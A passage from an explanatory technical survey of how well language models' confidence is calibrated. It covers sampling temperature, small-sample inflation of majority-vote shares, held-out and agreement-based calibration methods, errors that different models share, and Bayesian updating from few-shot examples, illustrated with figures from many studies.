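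The model's chance of success on individual questions can therefore change even when the average is stable. This matters for Yang and colleagues' capability calibration. In the example, the expected accuracy μ changes on every question, so a confidence that matched it at one temperature would be wrong at the other.

### Choosing a temperature

If the share of a model's samples that give the same answer is higher than its accuracy, a higher sampling temperature should bring the two closer. The best temperature differs between models and has to be found by experiment.

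In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested models that compare two responses and decide which is better. They tried temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and between 5 and 30 samples, and got the best results with 10 samples at a temperature of 0.7. With those settings, they used the share of samples that gave the majority verdict as the confidence, and its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.109 to 0.261 across six judges on questions with an objectively correct verdict. The shares tended to be too high for Llama models, but were too low for a Qwen model on one benchmark. Raising the temperature should lower the shares, which would help the Llama models but harm the Qwen model on that benchmark, so a single setting for all judges is a compromise.

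In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) chose a temperature for each model. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. In this experiment, the other model had learned a secret word that it never wrote, and the oracle had to name that word. The experiment used 20 secret words, with 300 test cases for each. The oracle answered each case 20 times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. The table gives the ECE for four oracles, named after the models they are built on.

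| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.334 | 0.479 | 0.613 | 0.453 |
| 0.7 | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.338 | 0.260 |
| 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| 1.3 | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.117 |
| 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.054 | 0.131 |
| 2.0 | not run | 0.077 | 0.050 | not run |

At T = 0.3 every oracle was badly calibrated, because it repeated the same answer whether or not the answer was right. The best temperature for calibration ranged from 1.0 for Qwen3-8B to 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. Gemma-2-9B did best at 1.75, with an ECE of 0.040. Accuracy changed much less than ECE. For Gemma-2-9B, raising T from 0.3 to 2.0 lowered accuracy from 0.218 to 0.204 and reduced ECE by more than 90%.

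Torrielli and colleagues find a good temperature without testing every value on the full data by picking the one at which the mean share matches the accuracy on a few labelled secret words. Five words were enough to come close to the best ECE on the remaining words, but those five words comprised 1,500 labelled cases. For Gemma-3-27B, this rule gave an ECE of 0.124, compared with 0.135 at the default temperature of 1 and 0.117 at the best temperature tested.

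The rule matches two averages, so it removes only the net overconfidence. Shares can still be too high for some cases and too low for others, which may be why no temperature brought the ECE of Gemma-3-27B below 0.117. Raising the temperature can also improve calibration while worsening discrimination. For Qwen3.6-27B, going from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the ECE from 0.327 to 0.077 but lowered AUROC from 0.864 to 0.770 and accuracy from 0.231 to 0.172. Anyone with enough labelled examples can avoid these losses by sampling at a temperature where the shares rank answers well and correcting the shares afterwards. At T = 0.7, where the AUROC was 0.863, correcting the shares with an increasing function fitted to half of the cases reduced the ECE on the other half from 0.210 to 0.017.

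Torrielli and colleagues also sharpened the distribution over whole responses instead of each token, using power sampling. This method proposes changes to a response and accepts or rejects them according to the probability of the result. With the same exponent as T = 0.5, it gave a higher ECE than ordinary sampling on all four oracles, for example 0.263 against 0.193 on Qwen3-8B. The comparison is slightly uneven because agreement was measured over 10 runs of power sampling but 20 ordinary samples, and the number of samples itself affects agreement.

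### Why few samples make the leading answer look too strong

Suppose a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, and we draw three samples. All three agree in a quarter of such trials, which gives a top share of 1. In the other three quarters the split is two to one, which gives a top share of 2/3. The expected top share is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75,

although neither answer has a true share above 0.5. The error arises because the same samples decide which answer leads and how large its lead is. Whichever answer happens to be over-represented wins the vote, a case of the general inflation that comes from picking a maximum.

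The table shows the expected top share for two answers when one leads by different margins.

| True shares | 3 samples | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The bias is large when the model is undecided and almost zero when one answer dominates. With three samples, the average measured confidence is 0.75 when the model is evenly split between two answers and 0.79 when it has a clear preference. Using few samples therefore hurts discrimination as well as calibration. A single measurement can be further off than these averages. When the model is evenly split, three samples all agree one time in four, and ten samples all agree one time in 512.

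The same bias affects the experiments on temperature. A higher temperature makes the true shares more even, and a small sample exaggerates the top share most when the shares are even, so the measured top share falls less than the true one. A temperature tuned with 20 samples also compensates for the bias at 20 samples, so it may not suit 5 samples.

### How fast the bias fades

In their paper on semantic sampling, Wang and colleagues prove a bound on this bias. Let n be the number of samples, K the number of different answers, Δ the lead of the most probable answer over the second, and p the two answers' combined probability. The expected top share then differs from the leading answer's true share by at most the smaller of

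C × √(ln(2K) / 2n) and (K − 1) × exp(−nΔ² / 2p),

where C is a constant. For the ordinary top share, the proof gives C = 1.

The first expression applies however close the answers' true shares are, but halving it takes four times as many samples. The second shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but only if one answer has a larger true share than any other. For true shares of 0.7 and 0.3, K is 2, Δ is 0.4 and p is 1.

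| Samples | First expression | Second expression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.263 | 0.449 |
| 50 | 0.118 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.0003 |

At 10 samples the bound is 0.263, far above the actual bias of 0.012, so it is a poor estimate of the error in a particular case. It does show that extra samples help much more when one answer clearly leads. Between 10 and 100 samples, the bound shrinks by a factor of several hundred for a question with a clear leader, but only by a factor of about three for an exact tie.

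Wang and colleagues also give an approximation for questions where the top answers are close. It measures the lead in standard errors, m = Δ / √(p/n), and puts the bias at

√(p/n) × [φ(m) − m Φ(−m)],

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. For a tie between two answers, this comes to 0.40/√n, which gives a top share of 0.63 for 10 samples (the exact value is 0.62) and 0.54 for 100. When the lead is two standard errors, the bracket is only about 2% as large as in a tie.

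### Measuring the share on separate samples

One remedy is to choose the answer using half of the samples and measure its share in the other half. The second half isn't used to choose the answer, so the share measured there equals the answer's true share on average. In the example with two equally likely answers, the expected share is 0.5.

The held-out share is also a biased estimate of the true share of the model's most probable answer, because the most common answer in the first half of the samples is sometimes the runner-up, whose true share is lower. With true shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and three samples to choose with, the runner-up is chosen 21.6% of the time, and the expected held-out share is 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.61. This is right on average for the answers returned, but too low for the most probable answer.

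Wang and colleagues tested both versions on five commercial models and three sets of questions, with 50 responses to each question. The held-out share had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but by only 0.006 to 0.020, leaving an ECE between 0.17 and 0.67. On SimpleQA, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean top share of 0.835 and an accuracy of 0.482. Almost none of that gap comes from stopping at 50 samples. The model repeats wrong answers, so drawing more responses would barely reduce the gap.

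The held-out share can have a lower ECE without being a better estimate, because any method that lowers an overconfident model's confidence reduces its ECE. Wang and colleagues prove that, for close questions on which the model is overconfident, the held-out version brings the ECE nearer to its value with unlimited samples only when the lead is below about 0.61 standard errors. With 50 samples and two main answers, this limit is a lead of 0.087. For somewhat larger leads, the held-out version lowers the ECE so much that it ends up further from its value with unlimited samples.

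### How many samples are enough

The number of samples needed depends on whether the aim is a useful signal or an accurate probability. Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, found that three to five samples already help. Ten worked best for the judges in Radharapu and colleagues' study. Torrielli and colleagues recomputed their results using only the first few of the 20 answers, keeping the temperature fixed for each oracle.

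| Samples | ECE, Qwen3-8B | ECE, Gemma-2-9B | ECE, Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.307 | 0.223 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.198 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.097 |
| 20 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.117 |

Most of the gain came by the tenth sample. Part of it came from better answers rather than better shares, since the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's most common answer rose from 0.285 with three samples to 0.402 with 20. AUROC needed fewer samples, and for Qwen3-8B it was already 0.808 with three and 0.829 with 20. For Gemma-3-27B, the ECE was slightly worse with 20 samples than with 10. This can happen when the true shares are too low, because a small sample inflates the measured share and so offsets some of the underconfidence.

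Ten samples give only a rough estimate of confidence on any single question. If an answer's true share is 0.6, the standard error of its measured share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.15, compared with 0.05 for 100 samples. Ten samples may therefore be enough to rank questions or to calibrate a model on average, but not to tell a share of 0.6 from one of 0.7 on a particular question.

### Replacing many samples with one comparison per question

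Drawing ten or more responses to every question takes a lot of compute, especially with reasoning models. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, avoid this by combining information from many questions. Their method, BASC, draws two responses to each question in a calibration set and records whether they agree, so the questions don't need labeled answers.

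Comparing two responses to a question gives only a yes or no, so one comparison reveals little about that question. But if the first response's answer has a true share of 0.7, the second response agrees with it with probability 0.7. Across many questions where the first response had a similar score on some other measure, such as token probability, the fraction of pairs that agree therefore estimates the average share. This estimate isn't inflated like the top share, because the method doesn't select the most common answer.

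BASC then uses isotonic regression to fit a step function that converts the score into a confidence and never decreases as the score rises. In the invented example below, the middle two groups are out of order, so the fit assigns their average to both.

| Token probability | Pairs that agree | Fitted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 of 100 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 60 of 100 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 50 of 100 | 0.55 |
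| 0.90 | 80 of 100 | 0.80 |

The real method fits the individual yes-or-no results without grouping them first. After fitting, a new question needs only one response. A response with a token probability of 0.90 gets a confidence of 0.80. This confidence applies to that single response, not to the winner of a vote.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibration error of this confidence, measured against agreement, approaches zero as the number of calibration questions N grows. The error is at most of order N^(−1/6) × √(ln N), so even ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 64 times as many questions. They acknowledge that the bound is not tight for the calibration sets they used. The guarantee also covers only agreement, not correctness, so if a model reliably repeats a wrong answer, its two responses agree and BASC assigns a high confidence.

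In practice, agreement was close enough to correctness for the method to work well. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions. They used 36 combinations of model and dataset, each with 400 questions for calibration and 600 for testing. One version of BASC starts from token probability, and another first trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state.

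| Confidence | Responses per new question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC from token probability | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC from internal state | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Answer share | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

With one response, BASC matched the ECE of an answer share computed from 100 responses, but it was much worse at ranking answers. It gives the same confidence to every response with the same score, while repeated sampling can give those responses different confidences. Averaging over responses with the same score may also explain how BASC could have a lower ECE than the answer share it estimates. If shares are too high on some questions and too low on others with the same score, the errors partly cancel.

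Zollo and colleagues drew the second response at a temperature of 0.7 and found no significant difference at 0.5 or 0.9. Changing the type of question had a larger effect. When they calibrated on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, BASC from token probability had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected token probability. The version that used the internal state had an ECE of 0.095. An answer share from 100 responses, which needs no calibration set, had an ECE of 0.035.

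## When samples agree, how often is the answer right?

Xuezhi Wang and co-authors introduced majority voting over sampled answers for language models in 2022 and called it self-consistency. They argued that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Developers now also use the winning answer's share of the votes as a confidence score, for example to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a stronger model.

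Whether the share is calibrated depends on how often the most common answer is right, and we can't tell this from the votes alone. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, and on every question the most common answer has a share of 0.6. We draw enough samples to make the measured share practically exact.

| Model | Plurality answers that are right | Share minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
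|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| B | 60 of 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 of 100 | +0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Model A is underconfident by 40 points, like the base models whose chain-of-thought mistakes lead to many different answers. Model B is calibrated, and Model C is overconfident by 60 points. Although Model A is worse calibrated than Model B, it has a better Brier score because all its answers are right.

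More samples give a more precise estimate of the top answer's share and remove the inflation caused by small samples. But the share settles at 0.6 for all three models, so extra samples cannot make it calibrated or show which model we have.

Voting also raises Model A's accuracy from 60% for a single response to 100%, but lowers Model C's from at most 40% to 0%.

### Early evidence in favour of agreement

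The first large comparisons suggested that real models were closer to Model B than to Model C. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested answer share on nine datasets covering arithmetic, multi-step questions, planning and family relationships. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4 and also tried two other measures of consistency. One is the winner's lead over the second most common answer. The other is based on entropy:

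1 − H / ln K, where H = −Σ p ln p,

p is the share of each answer and K is the number of different answers. The three measures can differ widely for the same winner, as two invented sets of ten answers show.

| Answers | Answer share | Lead | Entropy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six "Canberra", four "Sydney" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Six "Canberra", four other cities once each | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

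The next table gives Brier scores averaged over the datasets. The last column shows the best score among the other confidence measures the researchers tested on each model. Of these, they could test only stated confidence on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and tested only token probability on the Mistral models.

| Model | Answer share | Lead | Entropy measure | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179, P(True) |
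| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271, stated |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154, stated |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324, token probability |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.384, token probability |

All three consistency measures beat the alternatives. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering improved the Brier score for every model except the smallest, LLaMA-7B. The instruction-tuned Mistral did worse than the base version. Explanations also made the answers more accurate, which lowers the Brier score by itself, though Lyu and colleagues describe these results as effects on calibration. The low temperature may also have helped, because it raises the share of samples that agree, which offsets some of the underconfidence that chain of thought causes in base models.

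In *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with 16 samples per question. On MathQA, which consists of multiple-choice word problems, the answer share of the instruction-tuned Mixtral-8×7B had an ECE of 0.035, compared with 0.273 for P(True) and 0.220 for the token probability of the answer. On GSM8K, P(True) sometimes had a lower ECE than answer share. For the base version of Mixtral, its ECE was 0.070 against 0.173, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.201 against 0.156. The researchers explain that P(True) gave most answers similar values, which can match the average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones.

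Other work from this period found that the result depends on the model and how it reasons. In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) had models write a short program and took the program's output as the answer. Compared with reasoning in ordinary text, this lowered the ECE of answer share on all five datasets for two OpenAI models, but in only half of the tests for LLaMA 2 models.

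In *Mirror-Consistency*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that Qwen-turbo was overconfident on simple arithmetic problems from the SVAMP dataset. With 20 samples, the majority answer was right 79.1% of the time, and the ECE of its vote share was 0.196. If all of that error was overconfidence, the average share would have been about 0.99, so the votes were almost unanimous even though about one majority answer in five was wrong. Voting raised accuracy by only 2.2 points over a single response, as we would expect when samples rarely disagree.

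### An audit on harder questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding tested answer share on questions that the models often got wrong. Fifty-three students on a graduate course drew 50 samples for each question they were assigned, for a total of 265,000. They used three sizes of GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

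Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between the most common answer's share of samples and whether that answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, clearly above zero in every case. These correlations are a little stronger than they look, because an answer can only be right or wrong. If half the answers are right and every share is different, even a perfect ranking has a correlation of only 0.87.

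The table shows the results for GPQA.

| Model | Mean share | Accuracy | ECE | Entries with a share of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other most often, but its answers were no more accurate than the mini version's. Its ECE of 0.41 equals its mean share minus its accuracy, so nearly all of its calibration error is overconfidence. About half of the GPT-4.1 answers with a share of at least 0.8 were wrong.

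The students had not recorded which versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions, drawing 20 samples for each. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were both right on 48% of the questions, but their mean shares were again 0.89 and 0.82. Their ECEs were 0.41 and 0.34, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few questions.

Some of the agreement came from where the answers were listed. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 and GPT-4.1's from 0.46 to 0.39, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same answer across the different orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Fifty samples with the options in one fixed order can therefore agree because the model tends to pick a particular letter. Shuffling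 the options before each sample would spread those votes over several answers.

Stopping once the samples reached a consensus still saved computation, using an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### Wrong answers that different models share

Ding also ran a smaller test on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. At least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. As with GPT-4.1, the most consistent model was not the best calibrated.

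The Claude models often made the same mistakes as GPT-4.1. The table's last column shows how often wrong answers would match by chance, given how often each model wrongly chose each letter.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

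The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions they had in common. Some of these errors may be due to faults in the benchmark, since on one question every model gave the same answer and it differed from the official one.

Larger comparisons also found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, more accurate models are more likely to give the same answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

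*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses this loss as a number of independent votes. If k models have errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set.

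### When voting lowers accuracy

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, voting makes a right answer less likely. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often this happens on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama.

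Both results can hold because the gains from voting are larger than the losses. Suppose the right answer makes up 20% of the samples on 60 questions, where a wrong answer is the most common, and 55% on another 40. Single responses are right 34% of the time (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.55). A vote over many samples gets the 60 questions wrong and the 40 right, so accuracy rises to 40% even though voting harms most questions. The share of questions harmed therefore mostly reflects low accuracy. The votes were wrong on about 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, only slightly more than the shares that voting harmed.

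Voting would be safer if agreement showed where it helps. Bahuguna sorted the questions by the share of the plurality answer.

| Share of the plurality answer | Qwen2.5-7B, right | Llama-3-8B, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement was informative for Qwen but not for Llama. Bahuguna also tried accepting the answer when at least six of eight samples agreed and drawing 64 samples otherwise. This used about a third fewer samples than always drawing 64, but accuracy was within 0.002 of that method's, so it did not prevent the harm.

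Bahuguna leaves the failure of agreement unexplained, but lucky guesses probably account for part of it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, derives a limit on how well any confidence measure can rank multiple-choice answers if the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of a correct guess. The model then knows the answer to a fraction K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the questions. At best, a confidence measure ranks all the known answers above the wrong ones, but it cannot separate correct guesses from wrong guesses, so the highest possible AUROC is

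K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a.

Llama's voted accuracy was 0.313 with four options, which gives a K of 0.084 and a limit of 0.63. About 73% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. The limit for Qwen is 0.71. These figures are rough because real models do not guess evenly, but they suggest that Llama had little knowledge that could be detected from agreement.

Token probabilities did not show which votes were right either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model still typically gave that sample's answer letter more than 700 million times the probability of any other option. The reasoning seems to have settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

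### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often

The models Bahuguna tested and the GPT-4.1 family are not reasoning models. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, eight times in each mode.

The main measure is the probability that two wrong responses to the same question give the same answer. If three of five wrong responses give one answer and the other two give another, this probability is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-32B on four of the benchmarks.

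| Benchmark | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The probability rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes on five benchmarks. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The probability still rose in all nine cases with enough data, so the increase was not simply due to reasoning leaving only the hardest questions wrong.

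Reasoning also made the models right more often. The proportion of questions on which fewer than half the responses were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Wrong answers became harder for a vote to correct, but there were fewer of them. Answer share separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning. For the 32B model, AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.939 on MATH-500 and from 0.893 to 0.830 on the other benchmarks combined.

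Althoubi suggests that this concentration of errors explains why agreement failed in Bahuguna's tests. It can't be the whole explanation, because agreement failed there without a reasoning mode. Weighting the votes by other confidence measures did not significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and the weighted vote almost always chose the same answer as the plain one.

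*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found the same contrast on questions from the US law school admission test. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35–45% of the questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 points. The strongest models were unanimous on 89–95% of the questions, and usually even on those they got wrong. For GPT-5, voting corrected only 18 of 1,037 answers and made no correct answer wrong.

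### Agreement in more recent models

How often high-agreement answers are right can vary widely with the difficulty of the questions. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and financial reports. They measured agreement across altered versions of each question (for example, reworded, translated or with shuffled options), so their results do not describe plain resampling. The table groups 23,170 results by a consistency score that is 1 when all the answers match.

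| Consistency | Results | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

The researchers emphasise that 60% of errors had high consistency, but this is mainly because 90% of all results did. A consistent answer was right 94% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, and inconsistency was a strong sign of error. But in 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

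GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, 3.54 times as many as independent errors would produce. Some questions are harder for every model, which would create an excess even if the models shared no misconceptions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. A vote can only return an answer that at least one model gave, so no voting rule could have scored above 94.8% on these problems. A program checked the answers against the official ones, so a few of the 17 could be grading errors. On GPQA Diamond, all the models were wrong on 12.7% of questions asked without answer options.

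### Telling shared error from knowledge

Models A and C from the start of this section would produce the same pattern of votes, so distinguishing error from knowledge requires evidence beyond the votes.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors in which all 15 samples agree with the model's greedy answer. These errors did not become rarer in larger models, although other errors did. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a score based on agreement separated them from right answers with an AUROC of 0.461, compared with 0.882 for other errors. Such a score could hardly do better, because unanimous errors receive the highest possible confidence by definition.

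Signals from inside the model did better on the same unanimous errors. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.625, and a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.792. Adding the activations of a second model that read the same answer raised this to 0.866. A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B was unanimously wrong.

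That figure isn't directly comparable with the much higher 50–71% overlap in Ding's comparison, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included those that the second model got right. Tan's questions also had open-ended answers, which leave more room for different mistakes than Ding's four options do.

A second model can also help identify wrong answers, without access to the first model's activations. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When one model's samples agreed closely, the other models disagreed with it more if its answer was wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a test that takes less computation, because the second model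 reads the answer without generating its own. The test treats a low probability for the answer's tokens as a sign that the answer is wrong. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it ranked answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

The benefit depends on the accuracy of the second model as well as on its independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

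p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each misjudge 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. In tests on 15 open models, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one method of reading the models' judgments, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose slightly.

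Contradictory answers can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Suppose we ask two models separately whether Sydney has more people than Canberra and whether it has fewer. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, whichever city is larger. If both answer both questions wrong, each model's answers are consistent and the test misses the shared errors, so it gives only a minimum for their number.

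Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' activations to find false claims among those that both models had accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets.

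## How does the number of few-shot examples change calibration?

Solved examples show a model what the task is, so they usually raise its accuracy. The model stays calibrated only if its confidence rises by the same amount. A learner that updates correctly on each example would stay calibrated for any number of examples, k, so it is a useful standard for judging real models.

Suppose the task is to label film reviews "A" or "B", and two rules are equally likely. Under the first, "A" means that the reviewer liked the film, and under the second, that the reviewer disliked it. The learner can always tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one, but 20% of the labels in the prompt are mistakes. Without examples, it can only guess. If the first example is a favourable review with the label "A", Bayes' theorem gives the first rule a probability of

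0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The learner now labels new reviews by the first rule with 0.8 confidence. Over many such prompts, it is right 80% of the time, because 80% of the examples have the right label. Two examples support the same rule 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and otherwise they cancel out.

| Examples | What they support | Share of prompts | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
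| 0 | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | One rule | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | The same rule | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Different rules | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | The same rule | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Two against one | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Average accuracy is 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90 with k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 examples, and average confidence equals it in every case. The second example improves discrimination without raising the average, because it separates prompts that determine the rule from those where the learner still has to guess.

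This learner is calibrated only if it makes the right assumptions about how common each rule is and how often labels are wrong. Even then, it is calibrated across a mixture of tasks, not necessarily on each one. A learner that allows for many unusual rules will be underconfident on a benchmark that uses the obvious rule, even if it updates perfectly.

### Do language models update correctly on examples?

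Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a requirement of correct updating called the martingale property. If a model generates further examples itself and adds them to the prompt, its prediction must stay the same on average, because the new examples contain no new information. After one example, the learner above gives the favoured rule a probability of 0.8. If it imagines a second example, this supports the same rule with probability 0.68 and otherwise supports the other one:

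0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80

Falck and colleagues gave data such as 50 flips of a biased coin to six models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4. Most models satisfied the property when they generated 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common when they generated 100 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Falck and colleagues also compared the models' uncertainty about the coin with that of a correct learner, and found that GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips.

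A model's initial probabilities can be wrong, as can the way it updates them. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested gave heads too high a probability before the prompt included any flips. Base models gave heads a probability of about 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably, but 100 did not remove the error completely. The models' updates were close to correct, except that they gave older flips less weight. For example, if each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9, the total weight never exceeds that of ten flips, however many the prompt contains. Some discounting was reasonable in this test because the coin's bias changed halfway through.

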